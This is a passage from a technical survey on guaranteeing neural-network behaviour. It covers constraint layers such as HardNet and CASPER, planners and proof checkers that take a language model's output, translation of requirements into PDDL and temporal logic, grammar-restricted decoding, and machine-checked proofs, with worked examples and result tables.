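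The paper's tasks show that most of the verification problem may lie in the encoder. An image counts as melanoma if at least two of seven concepts are present, and a chest X-ray counts as abnormal if at least one of 14 is. A computer can prove properties of the skin rule almost instantly by checking all 128 combinations of its concepts. But the encoder's average F1 score was only 63 per cent for the skin concepts and 39 per cent for the chest concepts, and no other bottleneck model in the comparison had a higher average.

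Inspection can reveal that a concept has the wrong meaning, which a proof about the label predictor cannot do, but it covers only one image at a time. The highlights also depend on the generator. If strengthening one concept makes the generator redraw a neighbouring feature too, the highlights may include pixels unrelated to the concept.

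## Output layers that enforce requirements by construction

Some requirements concern only a system's outputs. For example, a car must never brake and accelerate at once, and a planned route must reach its destination without gaps. An engineer can guarantee such a requirement by adding a constraint layer, a final layer whose output satisfies the requirement for every input and every setting of the network's weights. The guarantee doesn't depend on proving anything about what the network has learned.

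A constraint layer's contract assumes nothing about the numbers the layer receives from the network and guarantees that the numbers it outputs meet the requirement. The proof covers only the layer's arithmetic, so it is no harder for a large network than for a small one, and it stays valid after retraining. Simple constraint layers are already common. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives as examples the sigmoid function, which keeps an output between two limits, and the softmax function, which turns a list of outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1.

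### Penalties and layers

Many engineers instead add a penalty to the training objective, equal to λ times the size of any violation, much as Semantic Loss does for logical rules. The penalty usually reduces the average violation on the training examples. But it is not applied after training, so nothing stops the trained network from breaking the rule.

Min and Azizan compared the two approaches on a simulated vehicle that has to steer past two obstacles at low cost. The table gives the average cost and the largest violation, added up over each drive.

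| Method | Cost | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 421.9 | 157.6 |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480.1 | 6.9 |
| Network with a constraint layer | 518.9 | 0 |
| Conventional safe controller | 948.3 | 0 |

The penalty removed most of the violation and the constraint layer removed all of it, but the cost was 8 per cent higher with the layer than with the penalty. The conventional controller was also safe but had a much higher cost, because it only makes the smallest safe change to each command and does not optimise the whole drive.

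A penalty can make violations larger when test inputs extend beyond the training range. In another test, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. The largest violation averaged 3.70 with a penalty and 3.16 without one.

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) adds that some problems have no solution once a penalty replaces a limit. Suppose the goal is to maximize y, with a limit of 4. If the penalty is only half a unit for each unit above 4, the score keeps rising as y increases, so no value of y is best.

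An engineer could also train the network without the limit and correct its outputs with a separate filter. This can give a guarantee too, but Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026) point out in *DiffSlack* that it can create a mismatch between the output the network learned to give and the action the system takes. With a constraint layer, training can measure the error after the correction, so the network can learn to allow for it.

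### Logical rules

Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, rewrite the rules as a list of allowed cases and give the network one output branch for each case. Suppose a car must pass an obstacle at least 2 metres to its right or to its left, so its sideways position x must satisfy x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2. The two branches turn the network's raw output u into

right: ReLU(u) + 2

left: −ReLU(−u) − 2

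ReLU is never negative, so each branch satisfies its own case for every u. If u is 0.5, the branches give 2.5 and −2. The network also learns how likely each branch is. The system has to choose one branch, because averaging the two outputs would give 0.25 and the car would hit the obstacle.

Hoernle and colleagues acknowledge that the number of branches can grow exponentially. Twenty rules that each allow two options can produce 2^20 branches, which is more than a million.

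*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes two other designs that guarantee that outputs satisfy logical rules. One of them, CCN+, clamps each prediction into the interval that the other predictions allow. Suppose the network gives 0.9 for "red light" and 0.3 for "brake", and values above 0.5 count as true. If red light implies brake, the value for "brake" must be at least as high as the value for "red light", so the layer raises it to 0.9. CCN+ is slow on large problems because it works with yes-or-no variables, so representing a position on a map with 900 squares takes 900 of them.

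The other design, Semantic Probabilistic Layers, removes all probability from forbidden combinations and rescales the rest:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Σ q(y′ | x) · c(y′)

Here q(y | x) is the network's probability for combination y, c(y) is 1 if y obeys the rules and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all combinations y′. The denominator is a weighted model count, which the layer computes with a compiled circuit. In the earlier braking example, this count was 0.724 and the combination "red light, car in front, brake" had a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336, so its new probability is 0.336/0.724, or about 0.46. Every forbidden combination gets probability 0, so the layer can never output one.

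### How CASPER enforces rules

CASPER handles variables with any finite number of values and avoids summing over all combinations. The engineer puts the variables in order and compiles the rules once, before the network runs.

Suppose a system reports the light, whether an ambulance is close behind, and the car's action, in that order. There are two rules:

- If the light is red, brake.
- If an ambulance is close behind, accelerate.

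The compiler starts with the last variable, the action. No action can satisfy both rules when the light is red and an ambulance is behind. The compiler therefore adds a rule about the earlier variables: either the light is not red or no ambulance is behind. It then repeats the process for the ambulance and the light. If no combination satisfies all the rules, it reports this to the engineer.

When the network runs, the layer goes through the variables in the same order:

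1. It finds the values that are still allowed, given the values it has already chosen. Compilation ensures that there is always at least one.
2. If the network's most probable value is allowed, the layer keeps it.
3. Otherwise, it chooses the most probable allowed value, t, and adjusts the probabilities so that t comes first.

The adjustment uses a small margin ε. Let A be the set of other values whose probability is at least p(t) − ε. The new probability of t is

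[p(t) + Σ p(j) + |A|·ε] / (1 + |A|)

where the sum runs over the values j in A, and |A| is the number of these values. Every value in A gets the same probability as t, less ε. The remaining values do not change.

For example, suppose the network gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the rules require the first value, and ε is 0.01. Only the second value belongs to A, because 0.5 is above 0.29 and 0.2 is below it. The first probability becomes (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405, the second becomes 0.395, and the third stays at 0.2.

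Here the formula gives the smallest change that puts the first value ahead by ε, but in other cases it changes the probabilities more than necessary. If the network gives (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), both other values belong to A, and the result is (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). The smallest sufficient change would give (0.405, 0.395, 0.2), which leaves the third probability unchanged. Konathala and colleagues accept this because their formula avoids a sorting step and runs faster on graphics processors. They prove that, as ε approaches 0, the layer chooses the same values as it would with the smallest change, so only the probabilities differ.

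### The cost of compiling

In the worst case, the compilation time is proportional to

(r + n) · k^(w+1)

where r is the number of rules, n the number of variables and k the largest number of values that any variable can take. The conflict width w measures how closely the rules connect the variables. It is the largest number of earlier variables linked to any one variable, including links that the compiler adds.

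In a chain where each variable depends only on the one before it, w is 1. On a Sudoku board, each cell shares a row, column or block with 20 others, so the last cell in any order has links to 20 earlier cells, and w is at least 20. With nine possible digits, k^(w+1) is at least 9^21, or about 10^20.

The engineer can sometimes reduce w by describing the problem differently. For route planning, Konathala and colleagues found that w grows with the size of the map if the rules are stated between neighbouring squares. They instead used one variable for the position at each time step, so each position depends only on the previous one. The route may visit a square twice, so the software removes any loops afterwards.

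### Paths, sums and Sudoku

In the route-planning test, a network receives a picture of terrain from the game Warcraft II and must output the minimum-weight path from the top left corner to the bottom right. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal. The table compares CASPER with an ordinary network, CCN+ and CTSketch, a faster method that approximates the rules. Training was limited to five seconds per example.

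| Per cent of test maps | 12×12, valid | 12×12, optimal | 30×30, valid | 30×30, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CTSketch | 62.8 | 60.4 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| CCN+ | 100.0 | 74.2 | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER, training only | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| CASPER, added after training | 100.0 | 78.3 | 100.0 | 11.5 |
| CASPER, training and use | 100.0 | 78.7 | 100.0 | 12.1 |

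Semantic Probabilistic Layers timed out on both map sizes. On the small maps, the network trained with CASPER but run without it did about as well as the ordinary network, so the guarantee and nearly all the improvement come from running the layer rather than from what the network learns during training.

In the arithmetic test, a network reads a set of handwritten digits and reports the digits and their sum. The reported digits must add up to the reported sum. CCN+ and Semantic Probabilistic Layers finished training only on sets of two digits, while CASPER handled sets of up to 1,024.

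| Per cent | 16 digits | 64 digits | 256 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sums without the layer | 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Correct sums with CASPER | 85.8 | 47.4 | 10.3 |
| Sums that match the reported digits, with CASPER | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The layer helps greatly because the network classifies single digits well but predicts the sum badly. However, the layer cannot correct a misclassified digit. With 99 per cent accuracy on each digit, the chance of classifying all 16 correctly is 0.99^16, or about 85 per cent, which is close to the measured result. With 1,024 digits, only 2.4 per cent of the sums were correct.

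Compiling the rules for a whole Sudoku board would have taken too much computation, so Konathala and colleagues applied CASPER separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. One network reads the handwritten clues and a second fills in the board. At this stage, 66.0 per cent of the boards were correct with CASPER and 25.2 per cent with CTSketch. A logic program then solved the cells that a third network had marked as unreliable, which raised the results to 84.7 per cent for CASPER and 81.0 per cent for CTSketch.

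The theorem about CASPER applies separately to each set of rules that the engineer compiles together, which in the Sudoku test is a single row, column or block. Every cell belongs to one of each, so a change that removes a duplicate from a row could create one in a column. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a valid board.

### Linear limits on numbers

Outputs such as speeds, forces and budgets are numbers rather than choices from a list. For a single linear limit a·y ≤ b, a layer can move the network's output y to the nearest allowed point:

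y − a · ReLU(a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

Suppose the network outputs (2, 3) and the sum must be at most 4. Then a is (1, 1), and a·y is 5, which exceeds the limit by 1. The layer divides this excess by ‖a‖², which is 2, then subtracts the resulting 0.5 from each number and returns (1.5, 2.5).

HardNet extends this to several limits at once. Each row of a matrix A contains the coefficients of one limit, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds on Ay. The layer returns

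y + A⁺[ReLU(l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

AA⁺ is the identity matrix, so the formula can change each row of Ay independently. It sets any row that violates a bound equal to that bound and leaves every other row unchanged.

As a result, HardNet does not always find the nearest allowed point. Suppose the first number also has an upper limit of 2. The output (2, 3) already satisfies this limit, so HardNet keeps the first number at 2 and returns (2, 2). The nearest allowed point is still (1.5, 2.5).

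The guarantee requires that every input have at least one output that satisfies all the limits, and that A have full row rank, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. For a system with two output values, A can therefore have at most two rows. For example, the formula cannot handle separate limits on throttle, brake pressure and their sum, because the third row is the sum of the other two.

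The limits may depend on the input. A car that can slow down by 4 metres per second every second needs v²/8 metres to stop from speed v. The car's speed must therefore be at most 20 metres per second if an obstacle is 50 metres away, and at most 12 metres per second if it is 18 metres away. The layer can recalculate this limit from each new distance measurement.

Min and Azizan also tested HardNet on optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. It satisfied all the constraints and reached an average objective of −14.10, compared with −14.28 for a conventional solver, where lower is better. HardNet took 7 milliseconds on the test set, while the solver took 1,182.

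### Nearest points and curved limits

Πnet finds the nearest allowed point for any convex set of outputs that it can split into simple parts. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. The allowed positions for passing an obstacle on the left or the right do not form a convex set, because a straight line from one side to the other runs through the obstacle.

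The method splits the requirement into linear equalities and separate limits, then alternates between them. Grontas and colleagues prove that this approaches the nearest allowed point if some output satisfies the limits with room to spare. In practice, the layer stops after a fixed number of rounds, and its output then satisfies every equality exactly but may slightly exceed a limit.

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, handle curved limits by replacing them with straight ones near the current output, correcting the output and repeating. Each step is

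y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

where J contains the slopes of the limits, r is the amount by which y breaks them, and ε here is a damping constant that prevents large steps. Take the limit y² ≤ 4 and a network output of 3. Without damping, the first three steps give about 2.167, 2.006 and 2.00001. The output gets very close to 2, but it is still slightly too large after any finite number of steps.

The proof that violations shrink towards zero requires that the limits change at a bounded rate, that the total violation vary smoothly, and that the correction never get stuck at a point that breaks a limit. The last condition can fail in simple cases. Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 1 unit from the centre of an obstacle, so x² + y² ≥ 1. At the centre, both slopes of x² + y² are zero, so the formula doesn't move the vehicle.

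Goertzen and colleagues tested HardNet++ with 500 correction steps on a vehicle-control problem with 50 variables and 80 limits. Over 100 starting positions, the largest remaining violation was 0.058 for the equations of motion, 0.010 for the controls and 0.006 for the obstacle. With a training penalty instead, the figures were 0.209, 0.109 and 0.045. The average objective value was 1.4 per cent above the optimum with HardNet++ and 24.8 per cent above with the penalty.

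DiffSlack rewrites each inequality g ≤ 0 as the equation g + s² = 0. Since s² is never negative, any solution satisfies the original inequality. The network predicts s along with its main output, which gives the correction a better starting point. Wang and colleagues used the method to plan vehicle paths with 200 limits on collisions, curvature and spacing. They prove convergence only for outputs that start close enough to the allowed set, and use a first stage of training to bring outputs near it.

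| Method | Main conditions | What the layer guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| CASPER | Logical rules that can all hold together | The compiled rules, exactly |
| HardNet | Compatible linear limits, full row rank | All limits, exactly |
| Πnet | A convex set with room inside its limits | Equalities exactly, other limits approximately |
| HardNet++ | Smooth limits where corrections cannot get stuck | All limits, approximately |
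| DiffSlack | Smooth inequalities and a nearby starting point | All limits, approximately |

An approximate guarantee needs a stated tolerance before a contract can rely on it. If an engineer can prove that the output never exceeds a limit by more than 0.01, setting the limit at 3.99 ensures that the output never exceeds 4. Measuring the largest error over 100 tests does not prove this for other inputs. Without such a proof, the system could compute how far each output still violates the requirement and brake whenever the violation is too large. Even the exact formulas need a small allowance for rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

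### Training through a correction

Moving outputs to the nearest allowed point can slow training. Under the limit "sum at most 4", the raw outputs (2, 3) and (3, 4) both become (1.5, 2.5). Both therefore produce the same final error, which gives training no signal about which is better.

*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) avoids this by giving every raw output a different corrected output. Its layer takes the line from a fixed point inside a convex allowed set to the raw output, and cuts it at the boundary if it extends beyond the set. The layer then multiplies the line's length by a factor r, which is always below 1 and grows with the raw output's distance from the fixed point.

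If the fixed point is (0, 0), the output (2, 3) first becomes (1.6, 2.4), which adds up to 4. With r = 0.9, the final output is (1.44, 2.16). The layer's output never exceeds the limit, but it can never reach the boundary either. If the best action lies on the boundary, such as braking with full force, the network can only approach it by producing larger and larger raw outputs.

CASPER has a similar problem because its correction gives nearly equal probabilities to several values. Konathala and colleagues add a training term that penalises the distance between the probabilities before and after the correction. On the route-planning task, this raised the share of optimal paths by about one percentage point.

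### Consistent outputs and correct outputs

All of CASPER's paths on the 30×30 maps are valid, as guaranteed, but only 12.1 per cent are optimal. About 60 per cent have a total cost more than 10 per cent above the optimum. The rules require a connected path to the goal but do not cover the cost of crossing water or mountains.

A constraint layer's guarantee holds for any weights, including the random weights before training. An untrained network with CASPER would also produce a valid path for every map. The guarantee is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything about the terrain.

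The same limitation is more serious when a rule links an action to a concept. Suppose a layer enforces "red light implies brake", and the network gives a probability of 0.9 to "red light" but only 0.02 to "brake". The most likely combination, "red light and accelerate", is forbidden. The layer can satisfy the rule by changing either part:

| Layer | Reported light | Action |
|---|---|---|
| CASPER, light before action | red | brake |
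| CASPER, action before light | not red | accelerate |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layers, most likely allowed combination | not red | accelerate |

In the last row, "red light and brake" starts with a probability of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, and "no red light and accelerate" starts with 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. Rescaling raises the second probability to 83 per cent. The layer therefore enforces the rule by making "no red light" the more probable output, although the network detected a red light with 90 per cent confidence.

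An engineer can prevent this by keeping the reported light fixed and letting the layer change only the action. The car then brakes whenever the network reports a red light. Like the earlier braking proofs, this gives no protection if the network misses the light.

Whether a guarantee extends to the real car's behaviour depends on the variables in the rule. A layer that enforces "never brake and accelerate at once" acts directly on the car's commands, so it controls what the car does. The speed limit based on stopping distance also requires an accurate distance to the obstacle. If a camera network estimates 50 metres when the obstacle is 18 metres away, the layer allows 20 metres per second instead of 12.

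A rule may also depend on a learned model of the physical system. In *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) use HardNet to train an observer, which estimates a system's state from sensor readings. The HardNet layer enforces a condition that makes estimation errors shrink. The true equations of motion are unknown, so this condition applies to equations that another network has learned from data. To draw conclusions about the real system, Bae and colleagues must assume that the learned equations are close enough to the true ones.

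### Wrong and contradictory requirements

A layer enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Hoernle and colleagues give the example of the rule that dogs have four legs, which is true of nearly all dogs. But a photograph may hide some of the legs, and applying the rule to the visible legs would then force a wrong answer. They also warn that a system may face an emergency in which breaking a rule would avoid something worse. They still think experts should define limits, partly so that engineers can test known worst cases against them.

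Rules can also conflict only in some situations. The rules "if the light is red, brake" and "if an ambulance is close behind, accelerate" conflict only when both conditions occur at once, so CASPER's compiler does not report an error. Instead, it adds a rule that the two conditions never occur together. If the network correctly detects both, the layer keeps the red light, changes the ambulance report to "no" and outputs "brake". This output satisfies all the rules but is wrong about the ambulance, and the engineer gets no warning. Checking the rules that the compiler adds would reveal the conflict before the system runs.

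Numerical limits can conflict for some inputs and not others. Suppose a motorway requires at least 16 metres per second, but an obstacle 18 metres away limits the speed to 12. If the network outputs 15, the HardNet formula adds 1 for the lower limit and subtracts 3 for the upper one, giving 13, which breaks both limits. The theorem does not apply here because no speed satisfies both limits, but the formula still returns a number. Before relying on the guarantee, the engineer has to prove that the limits are compatible for every input.

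### When enforcement changes accuracy

If every correct answer obeys the rules, an output that breaks them must contain an error, so correcting only such outputs cannot make a completely correct one wrong. This explains why adding CASPER after training could raise the share of optimal paths on the small maps from 59.7 to 78.3 per cent.

Individual parts of the output may still become less accurate. On the same maps, average accuracy per step between neighbouring squares was 98.3 per cent for the ordinary network and 98.1 per cent with CASPER. To connect a path with one gap, the layer may have to change several steps that were correct.

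Moving a numerical output to the nearest point of a convex set never takes it further from a correct answer in that set, but HardNet's correction can. Suppose the first number may be at most 2 and the sum at most 4. If the correct answer is (1, 3) and the network outputs (2, 3), the nearest allowed point is (1.5, 2.5), which reduces the error from 1 to about 0.71. HardNet returns (2, 2), which increases the error to about 1.41.

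Training with the layer in place can compensate for this. Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class, networks with HardNet can approximate every function in that class that obeys the limits. The theorem requires inputs from a bounded range and coefficients that vary continuously. In their test with 50 training points, the limits also supplied information about regions without data, and the average squared error fell from 1.85 to 0.16.

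A rule can also improve one measure of accuracy while worsening another. Hoernle and colleagues used CIFAR-100, whose 100 image classes form 20 groups, such as trees. They required the network to give a high probability to one group, even when no single class had a high probability.

| Per cent | Correct class | Correct group | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.0 | 84.0 | 83.8 |
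| Training penalty | 75.3 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4 | 85.4 | 100.0 |

MultiplexNet chose the group slightly more accurately and the class slightly less accurately. The rule forces the network to be confident about every image. For the 14.6 per cent of images that it placed in the wrong group, it satisfied the rule by giving a high probability to a wrong answer.

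## Planners, solvers and proof checkers that take a network's output

A constraint layer adjusts a network's answer to obey stated rules. Engineers can also pass the network's output to a separate program. In one design, the network translates an image or a written request into a formal problem, which a planner or solver then solves. In another, the network proposes an answer and a checker accepts or rejects it. Engineers can prove a planner or checker correct, but the guarantee covers only the formal problem it receives.

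### A task with three blocks

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines a planning task as a set of states S, a set of actions A, an initial state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a function γ. γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and is undefined if a is not possible in s. A plan is a list of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in G.

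Suppose a robot arm faces a table with three blocks, and someone asks it to put block a on block b. A photograph shows block c on top of a.

- Objects: a, b and c.
- Initial state: c is on a, a and b are on the table, b and c are clear (nothing is on top of them), and the hand is empty.
- Actions: pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, lift it off another block, or stack it on another block.
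- Goal: a is on b.

Each action has preconditions and effects. The robot can pick up block a only if its hand is empty and a is on the table with nothing on top of it. Afterwards, the hand holds a. There are only 22 possible states, so a planner can search them all. The shortest plan has four steps: lift c off a, put c down, pick up a, and stack a on b.

Checking a plan is easier than finding one. Starting from the initial state, the checker tests each action's preconditions and applies the action's effects, then tests whether the final state meets the goal.

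Now suppose the network misses that c is on a, and outputs that all three blocks are on the table and clear. The planner returns two steps, which are to pick up a and stack it on b. The checker accepts them because both actions are possible in the state the network described. The plan is provably correct and the shortest for that problem. On the real table, the robot lifts a with c still on top, and c may fall.

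Some translation errors are easier to notice than others. If the network omits the fact that *a* is on the table, no action can move *a*, and the planner reports that the problem has no solution. But an omitted part of the goal usually goes unnoticed. If the person asks for *a* on *b* and *b* on *c*, and the network writes only "*a* is on *b*", the planner returns a valid plan for half the request.

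### Writing the problem or proposing the plan

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of using a language model to write problems for a planner. The problems are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for such tasks. A human expert writes a domain file with the rules for the actions. GPT-4 reads a description in English and writes a problem file with the objects, initial state and goal. An existing planner then searches for a plan.

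This system solved 90 per cent of 20 block-stacking problems, while 30 per cent of the plans GPT-4 wrote itself were correct. The translation needed a worked example in the prompt, and without one the system solved no problems in any of seven domains. In one file, GPT-4 invented a predicate and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues for the other arrangement. The language model proposes a plan, and a set of critics tests it, which can include VAL, a standard checker for PDDL plans. If a critic finds a fault, its message goes into the next prompt and the model tries again. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, a language model solved 82 per cent of block-stacking problems and 70 per cent of delivery problems. It solved only about 10 per cent of the block problems when the names were disguised.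 VAL still checked every plan the system returned, so the language model's failures reduced the number of plans returned without making any of them incorrect.

The checker has to be a separate program. One paper reports that when a language model checked its own answers to puzzles like map colouring, results got worse because it rejected correct colourings it had already found.

The parts that an engineer must trust are similar in the two arrangements:

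| Part | Network writes the problem | Network proposes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the actions | must be right | must be right |
| Initial state and goal | the network's translation must be right | must be right, and must come from somewhere else |
| Search for a plan | needs no trust if a checker tests the plan | needs no trust |
| Plan checker | must be right | must be right |

A plan checker can't confirm a planner's report that no plan exists or that a plan is the shortest, so the engineer has to trust the planner or have it produce a separate proof. If a network also supplies the checker's initial state, the second arrangement has the same weakness as the first, and the checker would accept "pick up a, stack a on b" for the table with the overlooked block.

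Using a planner makes sense when the whole task can be written in its language, and *LLM-Modulo* acknowledges that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient in that case. Critics don't require a formal description of the whole task, because each can test one aspect of a plan, such as a travel budget.

### Valid files with the wrong meaning

*Planetarium* (2024) tested how well language models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. It converts the generated problem and a reference problem into graphs and checks whether they describe the same task, regardless of what the objects are named. Of the files GPT-4o produced, 94.4 per cent were valid and plausible, but only 24.8 per cent were correct.

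Newer models do much better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran three models on about 60 of these problems each. Each model had up to three attempts, with feedback from a parser, a planner, VAL and a separately prompted language model that compared the file with the description. The table shows how often VAL accepted a plan for the generated file and how often the file had the same meaning as the reference.

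| Per cent | Valid plan, no example | Same meaning, no example | Valid plan, one example | Same meaning, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0 | 26.7 | 83.3 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

When GPT-5.5 was given no example, all 59 of its files passed the automatic checks, but four described a different task. Opus 4.7 made no such errors. However, the task descriptions are fairly formal and already structured much like the PDDL file, while ordinary requests leave out more information.

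On problems with durations and numerical quantities, the two stronger models' files passed the checks 93 to 100 per cent of the time but matched the reference only 7 to 25 per cent of the time. The comparison with the reference is stricter than a test of meaning, because it rejects files that encode the same task differently. But some mismatches were real errors, such as leaving out the quantity to minimise. A planner might then return a valid route when the user had asked for the fastest one.

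The language model that compared files with descriptions was often wrong. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 files by hand and found that it had accepted three of the seven unfaithful ones and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. Its feedback may also have made files worse. On a set of delivery and satellite problems, repair raised GPT-4.1-mini's acceptance rate from 40.0 to 41.7 per cent but lowered the share of files that matched the reference from 66.7 to 56.7 per cent.

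A narrower translation task is easier to get right. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate only the goals, which video game testers had written informally. All six were right more than 92 per cent of the time, the best 96 per cent. *PDDLCoder* (2026) gives a model the broader task of writing the rules for the actions as well, and has it revise them repeatedly. On 106 problems from four new domains, its plans worked in a separate simulation 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with up to 74.5 per cent for language models that planned directly.

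### Requirements in temporal logic

Engineers also translate requirements into linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. GPT 5.2 was right 83 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 75 per cent. Only two of the 450 formulas had a syntax error. Far more left out part of the requirement or stayed true when the requirement was violated.

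The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17 per cent of the formulas for it were correct, often because the implication pointed the wrong way. The braking car can show the mistake. Suppose the requirement is that the car may accelerate only if there is no red light. The two candidate formulas are:

correct: always (accelerate ⇒ no red light)

wrong: always (no red light ⇒ accelerate)

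A car that accelerates at a red light violates the correct formula but satisfies the wrong one, because the wrong formula's condition, "no red light", doesn't hold. A verifier could therefore prove the wrong formula for a car that never stops.

Automatic checks of the formula alone would not catch this. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests whether each formula can be true and whether it is non-trivial. Of its outputs, 86.2 per cent passed, but only 27.8 per cent had the same meaning as the reference.

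Some requirements have more than one plausible meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) gives the example "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", which could mean reaching it once or repeatedly. On 36 difficult requirements, a small model's accuracy was 50.0 per cent when only an expert's reading counted as correct, and 63.9 per cent when other plausible readings also counted. Even with a better translator, someone would have to ask the person who wrote such a requirement which meaning was intended.

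### Restricting the output to a grammar

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Grammar-restricted generation gives probability 0 to any token that would break the grammar and rescales the other probabilities. The finished text then follows the grammar whatever the network's weights are, much as with a constraint layer.

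Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, work out what this does to correctness. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. An allowed answer Y with T tokens then has the probability

P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

No Zₜ exceeds 1, so the restriction can't make the correct answer less likely, provided the grammar allows that answer.

The theorem depends on treating an answer in the wrong format as wrong and on keeping any earlier reasoning fixed. Suppose a model has to name the colour of a red traffic light. It gives a probability of 0.3 to "red", 0.1 to "green" and 0.6 to "The", which would begin a description of the picture. If the grammar allows only the two colours, the probability of "red" rises to 0.75. But if the model would have named the right colour 95 per cent of the time after describing the picture, someone reading its unconstrained answers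 would have found 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.95, or 87 per cent, of them correct.

Experiments fit this account. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names and return the result in JSON. Qwen3.5-9B was right 77 per cent of the time when it had to reason inside the JSON. When it reasoned freely and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, then put its answer into JSON, 89.6 per cent of the answers were right without the restriction and 91.6 per cent with it. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that letting a small model write a free draft first raised its share of correct and valid answers on school mathematics problems from 49 to 74 per cent.

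The prompt can also do damage that people might blame on the restriction. *LTLGuard* reports these results for Qwen2.5-14B on 70 requirements:

| Set-up | Valid formulas, per cent | Correct meaning, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.7 | 68.5 |
| Grammar added to the prompt | 57.1 | 34.2 |
| Grammar in the prompt, restricted output | 97.1 | 50.0 |
| The same, with similar worked examples | 95.7 | 75.7 |

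Restricting the output helped when the prompt stayed the same. Adding the grammar to the prompt caused the loss, and worked examples more than offset it.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 requests into calendar entries, with and without a grammar restricting its output. All the entries were valid either way, but the share with the right content fell from 91.5 per cent without the grammar to 48.0 per cent with it. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept. Since the unrestricted entries were already valid, a grammar that allowed the same text would have changed almost nothing. The cause is therefore probably some other difference, such as the prompt, or a grammar that allowed fewer layouts than the validity test did. *ORDER* (2026) similarly found that a full grammar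 made a small model write robot programs that compiled but did the wrong thing, and that forcing only the opening of each program worked better.

Engineers can prevent syntax errors by having an ordinary script, rather than the network, write the formal text. In *DUPLEX* (2026), a language model only extracts facts from the request, and a script puts them into a PDDL template. The facts may still be wrong or incomplete.

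### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics is the most favourable case for this kind of design. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of major results that the proof checker Lean accepted. Nobody needs to verify the networks that wrote these proofs, because Lean checks every step. A proof that passes is correct even if the network found it by guesswork, and a mistake by the network only wastes time.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that for every whole number n above 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If someone wrote "for some n" instead of "for every n", Lean would accept a proof for n = 4, which Fermat found in the 17th century, as a proof of that version.

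Mathematicians can guard against this because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. They can read the statement and the definitions it uses, and compare it with the original problem. They have to make this check only once, while a robot needs a new problem file for each scene.

Software proofs have the same structure. seL4 is an operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of C. Its developers used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that the code meets a formal specification. The simplest version of the specification has about 3,000 lines, while the proofs have over 100,000 and took about 20 person-years.

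He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, automate much of that work. Their system searches for each proof one step at a time:

1. A small language model, trained on existing seL4 proofs, suggests several next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each step, and a repair program modifies the ones that fail.
3. Other tools look for counterexamples and discard any intermediate claim that turns out to be false.
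4. The system ranks the remaining options by the probabilities that the model gave to their steps, and continues from the best one.
5. If the search fails, an automatic prover attempts what is left.

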